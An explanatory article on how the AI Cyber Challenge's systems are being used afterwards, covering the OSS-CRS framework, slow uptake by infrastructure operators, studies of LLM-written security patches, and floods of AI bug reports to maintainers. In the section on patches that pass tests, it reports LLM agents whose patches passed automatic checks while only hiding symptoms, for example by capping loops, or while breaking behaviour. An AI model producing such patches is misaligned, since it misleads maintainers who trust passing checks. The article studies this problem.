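Members of Team Atlanta developed OSS-CRS, a framework for running cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary computer. The user chooses a project and writes one configuration file, which lists the systems to run, how much processing power and memory each may use, and how much each may spend on LLM requests. OSS-CRS then prepares the systems, compiles the project and starts the search. All LLM requests pass through a shared gateway, which blocks further requests from a system that has spent its budget. The systems exchange results through a shared folder, so one can write a patch for a crash another found.

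Chin and colleagues first adapted three of Atlantis's bug-finding components, spending between one and just over four person-days on each. They tested the components on eight open-source projects using one 32-core machine, with a limit of 24 hours per project and $50 of LLM use per run. They reviewed every patch by hand before submitting it.

In March they reported ten previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. Maintainers had fixed three, confirmed another, and not yet responded to the other six. The version that Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented at a security workshop in August listed seven bugs in six projects, one of them of high severity. The later abstract doesn't explain the lower count. Maintainers may have rejected some of the reports or recognised them as duplicates. If so, that would be a good reason to wait for their replies before announcing a total.

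By August the team had also adapted components from every finalist's system. OpenSSF had taken over as the framework's host in April, as *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) announced. OpenSSF also offered to provide people to check reports and patches before they reach maintainers, and it hosts FuzzingBrain's system as well.

OSS-CRS works only on projects set up for OSS-Fuzz. There are more than 1,000 of these, each with at least one harness. According to Chin's talk, the harnesses define a project's threat model, but maintainers may not consider everything a harness can trigger to be a security problem, as the exceptions in POI showed.

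Maintainers can also use OSS-CRS to check a proposed change before accepting it. A flaw caught at that stage never reaches users, so there is nothing to disclose.

### Why infrastructure operators have been slow

Progress has been much slower in protecting critical infrastructure, which was the competition's ultimate purpose. DARPA has briefed several sector coordinating councils, through which each industry works with the government on security, and has introduced teams to individual operators. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that these introductions had "varying degrees of success". Theori, which sells a commercial version of its system under the name Xint, had signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure organisations.

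Nighswander said some operators don't understand how the systems would work in their environment, and others think their own security staff are enough. Some are interested but cannot get the necessary permissions, which he called the biggest limitation so far.

The competition's systems are also technically harder to use on industrial and medical equipment because they read source code, and operators often receive the equipment's software only as compiled machine code. Operators also struggle to test patches on their highly customised equipment, if they can patch it at all. Carney thinks the systems' ability to test patches could be especially valuable to them.

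Carney also expects operators to benefit indirectly, because equipment vendors build open-source packages into their products. But a fix helps a hospital or power company only after the vendor includes it in an update and the operator installs the update.

Cybersecurity Dive considers Trail of Bits' work on medical devices with the US Department of Health and Human Services the biggest success so far. Michael Brown, an engineer at the company, said the project had fixed many vulnerabilities by working closely with healthcare providers and their suppliers, but he gave no number. Trail of Bits could not use Buttercup for this work and had to build an entirely new system that analyses compiled code.

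## Whether automated patching answers discovery at scale

DARPA's main claim for the competition was about repair. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode from the month after the final, Carney said that discovery is important but "patching is where we really change the game". He had spent most of his career on automated discovery and welcomed more of it, but he thought there were now more flaws than people could deal with and that they lacked a way to produce effective patches in good time.

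The argument for automated patching is partly persuasive, because a project already behind on repairs gains little from a longer list of flaws. But the argument depends on patch-writing being the main cause of delay. If maintainers spend most of their time deciding whether a report is real, whether a patch is correct and when to release it, writing patches faster will not help them much.

### The time and cost figures

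Kathleen Fisher, director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said in the same episode that the systems took 45 minutes on average to patch a vulnerability and that each successful task cost about $152. She called that cost "super, super cheap" compared with a person's time.

DARPA's announcement of the results describes the 45 minutes as the average time teams took to submit patches, so the timing probably ended before anyone had judged the patches. Neither Fisher nor the announcement explained when the timing started or whether the average includes incorrect patches.

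The $152 covers only computing and LLM use, not the people who check the results. Maintainers still have to decide whether a patch is right, adapt it to the project and put it into a release.

### Patches that pass the tests

Zhang and colleagues give some idea of how large the missing cost is. They ran two simple patching agents on the final's 63 planted flaws. One was Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent from Anthropic. The other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent for security patches and one of the eight patching agents in Team Atlanta's system. Both used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The researchers gave the agents a working PoV and the sanitizer's report for every flaw, so the agents did not have to find the flaws themselves.

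Each patch went through automatic checks. The patched program had to build, the PoV had to stop working, and the program had to pass its functional tests. Two reviewers then independently examined the patches that passed.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 | 63 |
| Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | 53 | 57 |
| Flaws with a correct patch | 33 | 31 |
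| Flaws where patches passed the checks but none was correct | 20 (37.7% of 53) | 26 (45.6% of 57) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of the generated patches, but the counts add up only if they are numbers of flaws. Each agent ran three times on every flaw and needed to succeed only once, so a maintainer who received the patch from a single run would probably see a higher error rate.

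The LLM requests for both agents cost $341 in total, while the manual review took two person-weeks. At $50 an hour, that review would cost about $4,000, or 12 times as much as writing the patches.

Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom. Several planted flaws in PDFBox and POI made the program hang on a malformed document. For example, a loop might read a document piece by piece and never get past a damaged piece. The right repair makes the loop move on or reject the document, but the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of passes instead. With a limit of, say, 10,000, the PoV no longer hangs the program, and the tests pass because none of their documents needs that many passes. But the loop still gets stuck on the damaged piece until it reaches the limit, and a very long valid document may now fail to load.

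Other patches removed the flaw but changed what the program does. One flaw planted in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for packing and unpacking archives, involved symbolic links, which are files that point to other files or folders. A malicious archive can contain a link that leads outside the folder where the user is unpacking it, making the program write where it shouldn't. A correct patch checks where the link leads without changing the link.

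One of the agents' patches rewrote relative links as absolute ones. Suppose an archive contains a link called `latest` that points to the folder `v3` beside it. With this patch, the unpacked link points to `/home/ana/project/v3` and breaks when Ana moves the project. A reviewer might spot the loop limit at a glance, but to catch this mistake they have to think about what people do with an archive after unpacking it.

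### How accurate the finalists were

The finalists' systems were mostly more accurate than the two simple agents, but their accuracy varied widely. Zhang and colleagues give patch accuracies of 100% for Shellphish, 83.8% for Team Atlanta, 79.2% for Trail of Bits, 31.7% for Theori and 23.3% for FuzzingBrain. The two lowest figures come mainly from bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges, so they don't reflect those systems' typical performance.

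Shellphish's perfect record is also less impressive than it looks. Its system earned 54 points for patches, against Team Atlanta's 171, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the record partly to which flaws the system happened to patch and partly to its strict filtering. The system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which can expose a patch that blocks only one bad input.

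Patches were also the weak point in the teams' combined reports, called bundles. Of the 99 bundles the teams submitted, eight were wrong, and in seven of those the patch had failed.

### Newer models on harder flaws

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested two models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It used six flaws in software including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Each flaw needed changes in several places and had been disclosed recently enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the fix in training. The researchers generated 6,480 patches and excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

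Only 26% of the remaining patches removed the flaw without doing other damage. Another 20.1% removed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

The models did only a little better, at 31%, when given carefully checked information about the flaw and how to fix it. When the information about the cause or the fix was wrong, the figure was 15%. So a mistaken diagnosis in a bug report can also lead to a bad patch.

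More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile because they blocked the route to the dangerous code but left the code itself in place. In Spring AI, a Java framework, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and can therefore run commands. The models often neutralised certain characters in the input, whereas a sound fix would replace the component with a restricted version that no input could misuse.

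In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Keith Hoodlet, who led the research, said that only about 17% of the clean patches addressed the root cause. He may have meant 17% of all patches, since 26% of all patches were clean and removing about a third of those leaves roughly 17%.

These results do not show that newer models are worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. 1Password chose hard flaws and counted every attempt, while Zhang and colleagues used a mix of flaws and counted the best of three runs. Success also varied widely among the six flaws. Critics told 1Password that its cost limits and default settings may have reduced the models' performance. Both developers have since released stronger models.

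A patching attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. On average, about one attempt in four produced a clean patch, so each clean patch cost about $8 to $11. 1Password's figures exclude the cost of identifying which patches are clean. In its comments on the study, Anthropic agreed that patch generation has outpaced verification. It recommended checking patches by running the software instead of just reading the code, with experts still making the final decision.

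### Proofs as a substitute for review

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, whereas running a program tests only the inputs that somebody thought of or a fuzzer generated. A computer can also check each step of the proof. Writing such proofs has traditionally taken a lot of expert work, but if LLMs could do most of it, a patch might come with a proof that the repaired code never reads or writes outside its buffers.

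A proof like this would expose a patch that closes only one path to a buffer overflow. It would catch the link-rewriting patch only if somebody had already specified that unpacking must leave links unchanged. A proof that the program always finishes would not expose the problem with the loop limit, because a loop with a limit always finishes.

Proofs could replace part of the patch review for memory errors in C, where the requirement is easy to state. For many other flaws, they would shift the work from checking patches to specifying what the program should do. Maintainers would still have to write or approve that specification, much as they have to decide on a threat model.

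### Patches add to the reading

Meanwhile, maintainers have more to review. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites a count of 88,601 new CVE entries by 29 October 2026, 125% more than a year earlier. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), OpenSSF's chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some now receive hundreds at once, often from people who cannot answer questions about the flaws they report. Justin Cappos, who helped develop AIxCC's format, thinks AI tools have found and patched complex flaws better than expected, but in NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* he called many AI-generated reports "a lot of junk".

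Attaching a patch to a security report doesn't necessarily help the maintainer. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, the maintainer Neil (2026) describes receiving more security reports than ever, often with AI-generated fixes attached. He suspects that many people who send AI-generated contributions want to improve their GitHub profiles and do not use the software. If the sender cannot explain the fix, the maintainer has to check both the report and the fix.

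### Checked reports with fixes

GitHub and Microsoft responded to this problem with the pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe. The pilot is directly linked to the competition through Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) says the team behind MDASH includes several former members of Team Atlanta.

商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the pilot. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix before reporting it privately. They spent about two days on each of the six projects. That comes to about one hour of researcher time per report if one researcher worked on a project at a time, or seven hours if all seven did.

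A maintainer of the image-processing software ImageMagick, one of the six, said that just understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, a project that received 200 reports at once would need 100 to 200 hours to understand them. The pilot still required this kind of work, but Microsoft paid for most of it.

By 15 November 2026, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, gives a similar result for FORGE Lab's work on Linux, where 59 reports led to 38 fixes. Results are very different for Anthropic's much larger programme, which uses Claude to search open-source software. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects.

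| | GitHub pilot | FORGE Lab, Linux | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 99 | 59 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 55 (56%) | 38 (64%) | 629 (12%) |

A lack of suggested fixes probably does not explain the gap, because Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, is to include them where it can. The GitHub pilot was small, and all six of its projects had received money from a GitHub security fund. Many of Anthropic's reports may also be too recent for a fix. But according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said in May that the low number of patches reflected "a genuine problem", because its reports were adding to an overloaded system. It also thought its count missed some patches that maintainers had released without a public notice.

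### Unreviewed reports for projects that ask

Anthropic's reports are also delayed before they reach maintainers. Its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94.2% of those to be real, and Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity.

One response is to skip the human check. Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends unreviewed AI-generated reports to projects that opt in (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, October 2026). If only about one report in 17 is false, a well-staffed project may reasonably prefer to hear about flaws immediately.

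However, the 94.2% overstates how many reports a maintainer can use. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the project will not fix, for example because they fall outside its threat model, as the exceptions in POI did. Anthropic also lowered its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its own. Anthropic had sent the most serious findings for review first, so the rate for the rest may differ.

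The opt-in is therefore the most important part of the design. It lets maintainers decide whether they have time for unchecked reports, a choice they don't get from the people flooding other projects. But OSS Scanner speeds up only the delivery of reports, so a project that already has more confirmed flaws than it can fix has little reason to sign up.

### From a finished patch to a protected user

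A Netty maintainer in the GitHub pilot said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time. This supports Carney's view that discovery alone is not enough. But the maintainer's time goes into much more than writing code, and automation has shortened some steps far more than others:

| Step | What automation has changed |
|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Much faster |
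| Writing a first patch | Much faster, often within an hour |
| Confirming the flaw | Faster when there is a PoV, but people still judge whether it matters |
| Reviewing the patch | Tests and fuzzing catch some errors, but people have to catch the rest |
| Releasing the fix | Little evidence of a change |
| Installing the fix | Little evidence of a change |

The people doing the slow steps can also pause their work. From 17 September to 6 October 2026, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security operations and invited other projects to do the same. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that the foundation was following curl's example and that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching in the JavaScript ecosystem. The web framework Express, one of the six projects in the GitHub pilot, joined the pause.

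Delays after a fix are becoming more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Keeping the report private therefore protects users less than it used to, so he wants projects to patch and release faster.

In open-source software, a fix can itself help attackers find the vulnerability, because maintainers often add the fix to the public code before they release a new version. In the GitHub pilot, only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached an official release by 15 November. If the other 41 were already in public code, attackers could study them before ordinary users had an update to install. Automated patching makes this worse if it increases the number of fixes waiting for a release.

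Releasing faster leaves less time to catch patches like the one that rewrote links. Users who have had an update break something may also put off installing the next one. Anthropic's count of 629 patched flaws covers those that maintainers have fixed, but the company warns that users may not have widely installed the patches.
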